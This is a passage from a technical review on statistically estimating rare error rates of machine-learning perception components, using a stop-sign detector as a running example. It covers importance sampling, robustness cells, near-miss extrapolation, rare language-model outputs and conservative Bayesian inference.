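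A person or program also has to decide which conditions each image shows. If an image is 80 per cent likely to show fog and 20 per cent likely to show rain, CUBICS counts a miss on it as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in rain. Wrong labels make difficult conditions look easier. When Herd and colleagues moved results from clear days into the fog slice, even a small share visibly raised the estimate for fog. The same mislabelling had less effect on the estimate for snowy nights, which had more evidence.

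### Importance sampling

Instead of testing each slice separately, an engineer can draw images from a distribution that favours difficult conditions and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling. If Pr(x) is the probability of image x in operation and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from n images is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ e(xᵢ) · Pr(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where e(xᵢ) is 1 if the component misses the sign in image i and 0 if it does not. A miss in an image that is ten times as likely in the test as in operation counts as a tenth of a miss. The variance of the estimate is

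Var(p̂) = (1/n) · (Σ e(x) · Pr(x)² / q(x) − p²)

with the sum running over all possible images. If the engineer simply tests images as often as they occur in operation, this becomes p(1 − p)/n, the variance of an ordinary random sample. Ideally, the test would contain nothing but misses, each as often as it occurs relative to the others, and the variance would be zero. But an engineer who could construct that test would already know p.

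Suppose again that 1 per cent of signs are snowy, and that the component misses 2 per cent of those and no other signs, so that p is 0.0002. If half of the test images show snow, each miss in snow counts as 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth, of a miss. The variance of the estimate is then about a fiftieth of that from a random sample of the same size, so 10,000 of these images give about as precise an estimate as 500,000 random ones.

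If the component also misses one sign in 10,000 in ordinary conditions, p rises to 0.0003 and most of the speed-up disappears. Each of these misses has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or almost two, which is 99 times the weight of a miss in snow. These rare, heavily weighted misses account for most of the variance, so the test is only 1.5 times as efficient as a random sample.

Such a test can also appear much more precise than it is. Of the 10,000 images, 5,000 show ordinary signs, and in about six tests out of ten the component misses none of them. When that happens, the engineer estimates a miss rate of about 0.0002 with a standard error of 0.00002. The true rate is five standard errors higher, and the engineer could not tell this from the test results.

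If the test never includes some of the conditions in which the component fails, the estimate will be wrong however many images the engineer tests. In the earlier example of signs missed in front of red brick walls, q(x) is zero for images with red walls if the simulator shows only grey ones. As the engineer tests more images, the estimate then settles at a value 0.002 too low, while the calculated standard error keeps shrinking.

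A common safeguard is to draw some of the images as they occur in operation. If these make up a tenth of the test, no miss can count as more than ten misses, and no condition that occurs in use is excluded. These images have to come from real journeys, because a simulator without red walls will not produce any. In a test of 10,000 images, the engineer learns no more about unexpected conditions than from a random sample of 1,000.

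Choosing a good test distribution becomes harder as the number of relevant conditions grows. Betschinske and colleagues found that importance sampling is common in simulation studies of automated driving, but they found no application to road tests. To use it in road tests, an engineer would have to describe each route by its geometry, weather and traffic, and know how likely that combination was both in the test and in normal use. They think the idea has potential but consider it hypothetical for now.

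### Searching for failures

A search program uses the component's earlier outputs to choose the next test. It might start with a simulated stop sign that the component recognises with high confidence. The program slightly changes the light, the snow or the camera angle, keeps the changes that lower the component's confidence, and repeats until the component misses the sign. This search can find a failing combination in an hour that might not appear in a million randomly sampled images.

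The share of failures in such a search depends on the program and on when the engineer stops it, so it is not an error rate. Suppose the program finds its first miss in the 600th scene and then produces 400 small variations of it, all of which are misses. The share of misses is 0.17 per cent after 600 scenes and 40 per cent after 1,000, although the component has not changed. Neither figure reflects how often such scenes occur on the road.

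In another experiment, Sahu and Carlan altered traffic-sign images to produce patterns of activity inside the network that the original test set did not produce. The network missed 98.33 per cent of the stop signs in these images. This reveals a weakness, but nobody knows whether a camera would ever record such images. Sahu and Carlan say testers should check whether artificial inputs can occur in the ODD before using them.

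The same caution applies to scenarios that testers select for coverage. Borg and colleagues chose 25 of 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and direction so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The two collisions help to show the system's limits, but they do not mean that it would hit 8 per cent of pedestrians.

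Search is most useful for finding triggering conditions that nobody had listed. If the program finds many misses with thick snow at dusk, the engineer can define these conditions as a slice, estimate how often they occur and measure the miss rate on a fresh sample of such images. The conditions can also help the engineer choose q(x) for importance sampling. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only as far as the program is good at finding misses, and it does not put a bound on the error rate.

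Correcting the failures that a search finds may also do little for safety. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "5,000-year bugs", software faults that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Suppose a search finds 20 of these bugs, while ordinary driving reveals one fault that causes a failure every five years. Repairing that one fault prevents 50 times as many failures as repairing all 20 bugs. Zhao and colleagues cite research on large IBM systems in which, by their account, over 60 per cent of faults were 5,000-year bugs, whereas Littlewood and Strigini put the share at a third.

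The severity of a failure also matters. Abrecht and colleagues note that rare, severe events can affect safety as much as frequent, less severe ones. If each of the 20 faults caused a fatal collision and the more frequent fault caused only a sudden stop, repairing the 20 might well be the better choice.

### The case for a statistical foundation

Zhao and colleagues examine scenario-based testing in general, in which testers select demanding situations instead of waiting for them to arise on the road. The car industry largely prefers this method to driving enormous distances. The researchers argue that testers cannot determine from current practice when they have done enough, how much risk remains afterwards, whether the method always improves safety more than ordinary driving would, or how a simulator's realism affects the result.

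Testers often stop once they reach a coverage target. Such a target does not measure how likely a failure is, and it depends on the partly arbitrary way testers divide continuous quantities such as speed and distance into ranges.

Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario as a basis for estimating the remaining risk. They calculate it like Pai's sum, but with whole scenarios instead of single inputs. The statistical studies of automated vehicles in their survey all measure failures or driver interventions per mile, so the theory of per-scenario estimates is still largely undeveloped.

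Zhao and colleagues compare the two kinds of road test with two established ways of testing software. Driving ordinary miles resembles random testing, in which inputs appear as often as they do in use. Scenario-based testing resembles dividing the possible inputs into groups and testing some from each. Although random testing is the natural choice for estimating reliability and grouped testing for finding faults, research on software testing has shown that random tests sometimes find faults more efficiently. It has also shown that grouped tests can give a valid estimate of reliability if testers know how often inputs occur, both within each group and across the groups. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

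### Simulated conditions and real ones

Targeted tests often rely on simulators because the conditions of interest are rare or dangerous. According to Betschinske and colleagues, current models of sensors, vehicles and surroundings are not accurate enough for simulation to replace road testing completely, and small inaccuracies can greatly change the result. Replaying recorded camera data to new software avoids part of this problem, but it works only while the hardware stays the same, because the camera's resolution and position and the vehicle's vibrations all affect the recording. On a proving ground, the camera is real and testers can repeat a rare event many times, but the surroundings are much simpler than a street, and testers cannot make it snow when they need it to.

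Zhao and colleagues propose a measure they call risk estimation fidelity, which concerns how well the outcomes of synthetic tests agree with those of real ones. One simple way to include this agreement in a bound is to recreate real scenes in the simulator. A sign that the component misses in reality is one that it either also misses in the simulation or recognises there. Therefore

p_real ≤ p_sim + P(missed in reality, recognised in the simulation)

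The engineer can estimate the first term very precisely, because the simulator generates images with almost no effort. But the second term can be estimated only from real images. Suppose the engineer photographs 3,000 snowy signs and recreates each one in the simulator, and the component never misses a real sign whose recreation it recognises. The second term is then at most 0.001, at 95 per cent confidence. But if the component missed none of the 3,000 real signs, the engineer could put the same bound on the real miss rate from the photographs alone, without the simulator.

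The simulator helps more when the component misses real signs and the simulation reproduces those misses. If the component misses 60 of the 3,000 real signs, the photographs alone give an upper bound of about 0.025 on the miss rate. If all 60 misses also occur in the simulation, and a million further simulated images give a miss rate of 0.02, the two terms add up to about 0.021. This improvement is modest, and the slice is one where misses are common. For a slice where misses are rare, the engineer still needs thousands of real images or an independent reason to trust the simulator.

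## Using robustness checks and near misses to estimate the rate

Suppose the component recognises two stop signs but would have missed the second if the image had been slightly darker. A count of errors treats the two results alike. Engineers can learn more from the same images by testing small variations of each one, or by measuring how close the component came to missing the sign.

### Dividing the inputs into small cells

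A classifier is robust around an image if small changes to the image do not change its answer. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that a classifier can be perfectly robust without being accurate, for example by answering "dog" to every input. They therefore measure how often small changes lead to a wrong answer. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Both versions divide the possible inputs into cells, estimate the share of each cell that the classifier gets wrong, and weight the results by how often the cells occur in operation, as for slices. A cell is far smaller than a slice such as "signs partly covered by snow", because it contains only inputs that differ slightly from one another in each pixel.

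The engineer first chooses the size of the cells. In real collections, images of different classes usually differ by at least some minimum distance, so a small enough cell should contain only one true class. The closest pair of images with different labels gives an estimate of this distance. The engineer then estimates the weights without labels, using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each recorded input and adds up the bumps. Next, a program draws random inputs from each cell and counts the wrong answers. Finally, the engineer adds up the weighted results.

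Suppose that only three cells of stop-sign images occur in operation, and that a program tests 10,000 variations in each:

| Cell | Share of operation | Variations missed | Contribution to miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign | 0.90 | 2 | 0.00018 |
| Low sun | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00040 |
| Snow on the sign | 0.02 | 400 | 0.00080 |
| Total | 1.00 | | **0.00138** |

The component may well recognise the sign in all three original images, in which case an ordinary test on them would show no misses. The weights also matter, because a plain average over the three cells would be 0.015, almost eleven times the weighted result.

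Because the variations are chosen partly by chance, the total has a standard error of about 0.00014. Suppose the share of the snowy cell also has a standard error of 0.005, with the clear cell making up the difference. This adds an error of about 0.005 × 0.04, or 0.0002. Together, the two errors give a standard error of about 0.00025 and an upper bound of about 0.0019 at 97.5 per cent confidence. Even testing millions of variations would not bring the bound below about 0.0018, because it would not reduce the uncertainty about how often signs are snowy.

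### Results and assumptions

The two papers report the following results. The first three data sets consist of points on a square, and the Siemens points come from a public challenge on assessing AI. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

| Data | Test error | Plain average over cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.018 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
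| Synthetic points, sparse | 0.080 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.085 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

The estimates for the first two data sets are worryingly low. The method assumes that the data are representative of operation. If they are, the test error estimates the same probability, but the weighted estimates are about a quarter of the test error for the first data set and about a tenth for the second. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the classifiers being very robust, but a robust classifier still makes the errors it made in the test.

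Their upper bounds are still below the test error. For the Siemens points, they give a bound of 0.0049 at 97.5 per cent confidence, the same as the estimate to four decimal places. This figure matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but their formula uses the square root of the variance. With the square root, the bound would be 0.0088, still only half the test error.

One possible cause is the way the method assigns true classes. If a cell contains no labelled input, the method takes the classifier's majority answer as the truth. Suppose the classifier misses the stop sign in 90 per cent of such a cell. The majority answer is then "no stop sign", so the method counts the 10 per cent of correct answers as false alarms and records no misses. Dong and colleagues admit that voting fails where a classifier does worse than random guessing, and suggest that people might label such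 regions. They treat cells with conflicting labels more cautiously, counting everything in them as wrong.

The smoothing may also contribute. For the Siemens points, each bump is a fifth as wide as the square. Misclassifications cluster near the middle, where the data are dense, and wide bumps move some weight from there to easier regions.

For the two image collections, the estimates are higher than the test errors because small variations cause errors that the original images do not. But the variations are distributed uniformly within each cell, and real changes in light or weather may not be. If a camera would rarely produce the variations that cause errors, the estimate is too high. If snow changes the image of a sign more than any variation within the cell does, the results for the clear sign do not apply to the snowy one.

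Images also have too many dimensions for a complete set of cells. In Dong and colleagues' case study with a simulated underwater vehicle, each image consisted of 196,608 numbers. Dividing the range of each number in two would give a cell count more than 59,000 digits long. They therefore compressed each image to eight numbers and estimated the operational profile from those. They then turned the compressed images back into full ones and tested variations of a random selection of them.

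The restored images kept the main features of the objects but blurred the background. Such blurring could remove the red brick walls that cause the stop-sign component to miss signs. The calculation for images also leaves out uncertainty about the profile, which was the largest source of error in the three-cell example.

In their earlier version, Zhao and colleagues instead tested only the most frequent cells. They suggest testing enough cells to cover, for example, 99 per cent of operation, and possibly assuming that the classifier is always wrong in the rest. For the stop-sign component, that assumption alone would add 0.01 to the estimate, which is five times the limit.

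Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a real ground robot that recognised five kinds of sign, including stop signs. They compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. In their other image studies, adversarial training had lowered the estimated error rate. On the robot, it reduced average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

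### Classes taken from inside the network

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), a study of driverless freight trains, proposes dividing images by how the network processes them instead of by distance between pixels. Two obstacle images belong to the same class if an engineer could gradually change one into the other without changing the network's output at any point. Pictures of a car and a fallen tree may both produce the output "obstacle" but belong to different classes if every gradual change from one to the other passes through images that the network classifies as empty track.

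Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop the idea in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They group all images with the same true label and the same output, such as "pedestrian present, no obstacle reported", into a classification cluster, which consists of one or more classes. They estimate the miss rate by adding the probabilities of all known classes of missed obstacles to the probability of meeting a class that nobody has found yet. To be cautious, they assume that every image in an unknown class is a miss.

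Suppose that, in a test on 100,000 stop-sign images, the stop-sign component misses 60 signs in one class and 40 in another. If the engineer estimates the share of images in unknown classes at 0.0005, the estimated miss rate is 0.0006 + 0.0004 + 0.0005, or 0.0015.

The test uses several batches of random images, each large enough to contain every known class at least once. Batch size follows from the coupon collector's problem of how many cards someone must buy, on average, to complete a set. Peleska and colleagues had no public collection of real railway obstacles, so they invented an example with 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 classes of false alarms. Each group made up 2 per cent of all images. On average, it took 52,617 images to see every class, and batches of 90,000 always sufficed in their simulations. Five such batches, 450,000 images in all, gave an upper limit of about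 2.1 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence.

They do not claim that this saves any images. They calculate that an ordinary random test needs 367,702 images to estimate a miss rate of 4 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points, and they call the two numbers approximately the same. This comparison favours the cluster test because the denominators differ. The ordinary test uses only images with obstacles, while half the images in the cluster test contain none, so the cluster test's miss rate of 2 per cent of all images corresponds to 4 per cent of obstacle images. An ordinary test on the same mixture would need only about 188,000 images for the same margin.

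The cluster test would also need larger batches for rarer errors, because each batch has to contain every known kind of miss. If the 165 classes of misses made up 0.2 per cent of images instead of 2 per cent, it would take about 470,000 images, on average, to see every class at least once.

Peleska and colleagues hope to gain coverage. They argue that images which look different to people may not be different to the network, so nobody can show that an ordinary test has exercised all the network's relevant parts. They also count a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason, for example by recognising a hat only from the face beneath it. Such coverage may well reveal weaknesses, but a random sample from operation supports a valid bound on the error rate without it.

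Wiesbrock raises two objections to a method that matches this one. He doubts that its way of dividing the inputs will work for more complex recognition systems, and he points out that it assumes complete and representative training and validation data. The second objection is more serious, because the extra term for unknown classes helps only if the test images come from operation. If neither the training images nor the test images show snow, the engineer may find no new classes and conclude that few remain, although several could appear in the first winter.

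### Extrapolating from near misses

Many classifiers calculate a score and report a sign only if the score exceeds a threshold. The margin is the score minus the threshold. When a sign is present, a negative margin is a miss and a small positive margin is a near miss. Near misses are more common than misses, so an engineer can study how quickly they become rarer as the margin shrinks, and extend the trend to a margin of zero.

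Extreme-value theory provides a formula for this. For a wide range of distributions, the part beyond a sufficiently extreme value follows approximately one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. If u is a small margin at which the tail begins, then

P(margin < u − y) ≈ P(margin < u) · (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The engineer estimates the scale β and the shape ξ from the near misses. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−y/β), an exponential tail. If ξ is positive, the tail falls off more slowly than an exponential, and if ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit.

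Suppose the component misses no signs in 10,000 independent images, but 100 images have a margin below 2, and these lie 0.5 below it on average. A miss requires a margin 2 units below the start of the tail. With an exponential tail, the estimated miss rate is 0.01 × e^(−2/0.5), or about 0.00018. The following table also shows other shapes with the same average, and a second component for which a miss lies 4 units below the start of the tail:

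| Shape ξ | Misses per million, 2 units away | Misses per million, 4 units away |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 41 | 0 |
| 0 | 183 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 41 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could easily fit all three shapes. The choice of shape matters more the further the engineer extrapolates. At 2 units, the highest estimate is almost eight times the lowest. At 4 units, one estimate is 41 per million and another is zero.

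Subset sampling avoids this by measuring the tail step by step. Peleska and colleagues describe a version by Weijing Shi and colleagues that uses a series of weaker definitions of failure. For the stop sign, the engineer could write

P(miss) = P(margin < 2) × P(margin < 1, given < 2) × P(margin < 0, given < 1)

With an exponential tail as above, this is 0.01 × 0.135 × 0.135, again about 0.00018. Each factor is large enough to estimate from a few thousand images. Estimating an error rate of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ random images, but only twelve steps if one input in ten passes each step.

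The method needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, because the last step contains real misses. But the engineer must be able to generate new near misses in the same proportions as they occur in operation. This is feasible within one of the small cells, where a program chooses the variations, and Dong and colleagues use a related method there. But an engineer can't obtain a thousand new photographs from German streets on demand that all have a margin below 1.

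Peleska and colleagues reject subset sampling for two reasons. Their train system tolerates a 4 per cent miss rate in a single detector, so they do not need to estimate rates near 10⁻¹², and the method does not account for the network's internal structure. The first reason would not apply to a system with a much stricter limit.

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers can check such estimates on language models by running the models billions of times and measuring the actual rate. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using small models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a particular word or word fragment would be the model's first choice on random inputs. They chose outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They measured the true rates with more than four billion runs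 but allowed each estimation method only 65,536, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

One group of methods searched for inputs that produce the rare output and corrected for the search by importance sampling. The other group extrapolated from the model's internal values. The simplest of these methods fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the score of the rare output and the highest score, then calculated how often the gap would close. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. This fits the stop-sign example, because a search that finds real failures depends less on the assumed shape of the tail.

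In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer. Unlike a pass or fail result, this probability distinguishes a query that produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts from one that does so once in a trillion. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. By fitting the tail of the distribution of these probabilities, they could forecast harmful behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. However, the forecasts only cover queries of the same kind as those tested, and users may ask for something quite different.

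### Failures that leave no near misses

Extrapolation assumes that the near misses and the misses have the same cause. This is plausible for a sign that gradually disappears in fog, because the score falls as the fog thickens. But suppose that 1 stop sign in 10,000 carries a certain sticker, and that the component classifies every such sign as an advertisement. The sticker makes the score very low whenever it is present and has no effect otherwise, so it produces no near misses. The engineer can't learn about this error from near misses in fog, however many there are.

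A random sample of 10,000 images has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such sign. If it contains none, the engineer would estimate 3.4 misses per million for the second component in the table from the exponential tail, when the true rate would be about 103 per million, thirty times as high. A better fit would not help, because the data contain no evidence of the second cause.

The ordinary zero-error bound for the same 10,000 images is 300 misses per million at 95 per cent confidence. This is a much weaker claim than 3.4 per million, but the true rate is below it, because the binomial calculation does not depend on why the component fails. An engineer who wants to claim the lower figure needs a separate reason to believe that no such sticker exists.

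## Adding prior evidence and operating experience

Before testing a component, engineers often have reasons to expect few errors. They may have built similar components that did well in service, or have checked parts of the design thoroughly. The zero-error bound of about 3/n does not include this evidence. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each error rate seems before the test. After n error-free inputs, the assessor multiplies the plausibility of each rate x by (1 − x)ⁿ, the probability of that result, and rescales the distribution so that it adds up to one. High rates become much less plausible, because they would probably have produced an error during the test.

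In a Bayesian assessment, 95 per cent confidence means that the assessor believes there is a 95 per cent probability that this particular component meets its limit, whereas classical confidence describes the test procedure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) still compares the two, because people base the same decisions on either.

### Why a complete prior is hard to defend

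An assessor without strong opinions might choose a standard prior. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys prior favours rates near 0 and 1. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, an assessor needs 29,955 error-free inputs with the uniform prior but only about 19,200 with the Jeffreys prior. Neither prior is neutral. Before the test, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 is only 1 in 100,000 under the uniform prior and about 1 in 500 under the Jeffreys prior.

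Even with real prior evidence, an assessor's conclusion can still depend on guesses. Suppose two assessors are both 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The first thinks that if it is higher, it is 1 in 100. The second thinks that it would then be just above 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 error-free inputs, the first is 99.9995 per cent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the second only 90.8 per cent. They agree on the one belief that they could justify, so the whole difference comes from their guesses about how high the rate would be if it exceeded 1 in 100,000. If the test produced many errors, the data would soon outweigh such guesses. Zhao and colleagues warn that with few errors or none, the conclusion depends heavily on them.

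### The least confidence a belief supports

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids these guesses. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can justify, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior compatible with those beliefs would give.

Suppose the assessor holds confidence a that the rate is at most e, and wants to claim that it is at most b, which is larger than e. A sceptic may arrange the rest of the prior in the most unfavourable way. The probability a has to lie between 0 and e, and the sceptic puts all of it at e, where an error-free test is least likely. The remaining 1 − a lies above e. Any of it between e and b would support the claim, so the sceptic puts it just above b, where it counts against the claim but still fits an error-free test as well as possible. Bayes' rule then gives

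least confidence = a(1 − e)ⁿ / [a(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The second of the two assessors above held exactly this sceptical prior.

For small rates, solving for n gives approximately

n ≈ [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(a/(1 − a))] / (b − e)

where c is the confidence required. With e at 1 in 100,000, b at 1 in 10,000 and c at 95 per cent, the results are:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Error-free inputs needed |
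|---|---|
| 10 per cent | about 57,100 |
| 50 per cent | about 32,700 |
| 90 per cent | about 8,300 |
| 95 per cent | none |
| Classical bound, no prior | 29,956 |

A strong prior belief reduces the number of test inputs needed by almost three quarters. An assessor who is less than about 56 per cent sure needs more inputs than the classical bound requires, because the calculation makes the least favourable assumption that the assessor's doubt allows. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for whole vehicles. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the vehicle is 100 times as safe as human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

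The second-to-last row of the table deserves some suspicion. If the prior confidence already equals the required confidence, the assessor needs no tests, and the claim depends entirely on the prior.

In the formula for n, the prior subtracts the same amount whatever confidence is required. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the stop-sign component misses at most 0.0002 of signs, a tenth of its limit. At 95 per cent confidence, the assessor then needs 415 error-free images, compared with 1,497 under the classical bound. At the 99.99 per cent that Kläs and colleagues require, the same belief reduces the number by only about 15 per cent, from 4,601 to about 3,900.

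A prior of this kind does not make extremely rare errors testable either. To support a limit of one in a billion, an assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most one in ten billion still needs about 830 million error-free inputs. No amount of testing can support a claim below e, because the sceptic can always suppose that the rate is exactly e.

The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to know. After 1,000 error-free inputs in the main example, the prior that minimises confidence in b gives an expected error rate of 1.8 in 100,000, but another prior that is also compatible with the assessor's belief gives 4.9 in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another gives optimistic results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that if the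 assessor can justify further beliefs, fewer priors remain compatible with them, and the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

### What can justify the prior confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similarly developed and verified systems that later turned out to be as good as intended. If 9 out of 10 earlier components had an error rate below 1 in 100,000, the observed share would give an a of 0.9, but with only ten cases, the lower 95 per cent bound on that share is about 0.61. With an a of 0.6, the test requires about 28,200 inputs, hardly fewer than without a prior. Supporting an a of 0.9 at the same level of caution would require 29 earlier components, all successful.

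Somebody must also have shown that each of the 29 earlier components was successful. At 95 per cent confidence, that takes about 300,000 error-free inputs per component, or almost nine million in total, and it reduces the number needed for the new component by about 21,700. Nobody would collect this evidence for that purpose, but a manufacturer with a large fleet may already have it. Its relevance depends on how closely the new network, its training data and its camera resemble the old ones.

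Salako and Muhammad list other sources of evidence, including independent tests, robustness analyses and the quality of the development process. Experts can turn this evidence into a probability through structured interviews, as they did for a major study of nuclear risk in the United States. The interviews make the judgement easier to examine, but there may be no single correct value of a. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend repeating the calculation for every value that an assessor could reasonably defend. In the main example, an assessor whose range runs from 0.5 to 0.9 would need 32,700 inputs.

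Zhao and colleagues think the most promising source of prior evidence for whole vehicles is simple safety mechanisms that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. A camera network alone offers much less such evidence. The assessor must not count the same evidence twice. If the assessor raised a from 0.5 to 0.9 because of 5,000 error-free images, those images cannot also count towards n.

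### Finding the errors in an operating record

Vehicles in service meet far more signs than a test team can photograph, but their records are useful only if engineers can tell which decisions were wrong. Salako and Muhammad explain how to do this for a monitor that allows or blocks a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The log must include the software version, the conditions and everything the monitor needed for its decision. If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre and nothing else interfered, an engineer can judge the decision by what happened next. In one of their synthetic records, the monitor allows the manoeuvre when the vehicle is 20.9 metres from an object and approaching it at 7.3 metres per second. Later data show that the monitor should have intervened, so the engineer records a miss.

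Cases where the monitor did intervene are harder to judge. If the vehicle brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. The engineer has to use data recorded before the braking to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other road users would have reacted, so the verdict depends partly on a simulation. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such verdicts can be uncertain, but they leave this uncertainty out of their calculations. This is easier for the stop-sign component, because braking does not change whether there was a sign.

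Many operating records contain only disengagements, in which a human driver took over or the vehicle asked the driver to do so. Zhao and colleagues advise against using their frequency as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over because they are nervous or uncomfortable, which adds false entries. More seriously, neither the driver nor the vehicle may notice a dangerous situation that happens to end well. If the component misses a stop sign at an empty junction and the vehicle drives through, the log contains no record of the error. Drivers may also pay less attention as the system improves, so disengagements can become rarer partly because people overlook more errors.

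Suppose only one miss in five is recorded. A log of 30,000 signs with no recorded miss then supports an upper bound of 5 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. With CBI and 90 per cent prior confidence, the assessor would need about 41,500 signs instead of 8,300 to claim 1 in 10,000. That is more than the 30,000 the classical bound requires with a perfect log. An engineer could estimate the share of unrecorded misses by randomly selecting journeys and checking the component's answers against a map of stop signs.

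### What one error does to the confidence

After an error, the sceptic can lower the assessor's confidence further. If the component is good, with an error rate of at most e, the sceptic now supposes that its rate is close to zero, because a single error would then be very surprising. If the rate could be exactly zero, one error would reduce the assessor's confidence that the component is good to zero, and no later success could restore it. The assessor therefore needs to justify a lower limit above zero for the rate.

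Salako and Muhammad show that the result also depends on whether the log separates false alarms from misses. In their calculations, the assessor wants to bound the combined rate of the two errors. The figures below apply their formulas to the main example, with 90 per cent prior confidence and a target of 95 per cent. The inputs in the last column include the one on which the error, a miss, occurred.

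| Does the log give the type of error? | Assumed lower limit | Inputs needed with no errors | Inputs needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 in a million for both types together | 8,300 | 47,500 |
| No | 1 in a million for each type | 8,300 | 47,500 |
| Yes | 1 in a million for each type | 8,300 | 59,400 |
| Yes | 2 in a million for both types together | 8,300 | no number is enough |

If the assessor knows only that an error occurred, the sceptic can assume that errors are rare, but their total rate must be at least 2 in a million. If the assessor knows that the error was a miss, the sceptic can assume that a good component's errors are almost all false alarms, which makes a miss especially surprising. If the lower limit applies only to the total, the sceptic can assume that a good component never misses anything, so a single miss would show that the component is not good.

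The assessor with the less detailed log therefore reaches the more optimistic conclusion, even though both use a method meant to be conservative. In the example, the gap is about 12,000 inputs. In Salako and Muhammad's scenario, with a target near one in ten billion and lower limits of 10⁻¹⁵, the gap is the factor of a thousand mentioned at the beginning. For logs without error types, they suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. For two errors, the combinations are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each.

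The lower limits are hard to justify. Salako and Muhammad cite studies in which every leading pedestrian detector made errors. These studies make it plausible that a new detector will make some too, but they do not show that its miss rate is at least one in a million rather than one in a billion. With a limit of one in a billion for each type, the assessor in the third row would need about 136,000 inputs.

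### When more error-free data lower the confidence

The calculations so far assume that inputs are independent. Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor who is not quite sure of this, using a model in which the probability of an error can depend on whether the previous decision was right. They find that as error-free data accumulates, confidence first rises, then falls towards zero.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. An assessor wants to claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 100. The assessor is 90 per cent sure that the rate is 1 in 10,000, and otherwise expects it to be just above 1 in 100. The assessor also sees a 1 per cent chance that misses come in long spells, such as a period of unusual weather in which the component misses every sign, and that these spells make up 2 per cent of operation. The whole test falls either inside or outside such a spell.

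| Error-free inputs | Confidence if inputs are certainly independent | Confidence with the 1 per cent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 500 | 99.9 per cent | 98.8 per cent |
| 10,000 | almost 100 per cent | 97.1 per cent |
| 50,000 | almost 100 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 100,000 | almost 100 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

A component that misses 1 sign in 10,000 should miss about ten in 100,000, and would miss none in only about one test in 22,000. A component that misses signs only in long spells would miss none in 98 per cent of tests, because those tests took place in good weather. The longer the error-free run, the more it favours the explanation that misses come in long spells.

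The fall depends on the assumption that a good component's rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. An assessor who could justify some belief in much lower rates would have a third explanation for the long run, and confidence would not collapse in this way. Engineers can also address the doubt by spreading the test over different seasons, places and vehicles, but another 50,000 images from the same summer would not help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes similar worst-case calculations for tests with failures, and treats consecutive failures separately from scattered ones.

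### Popov's objection

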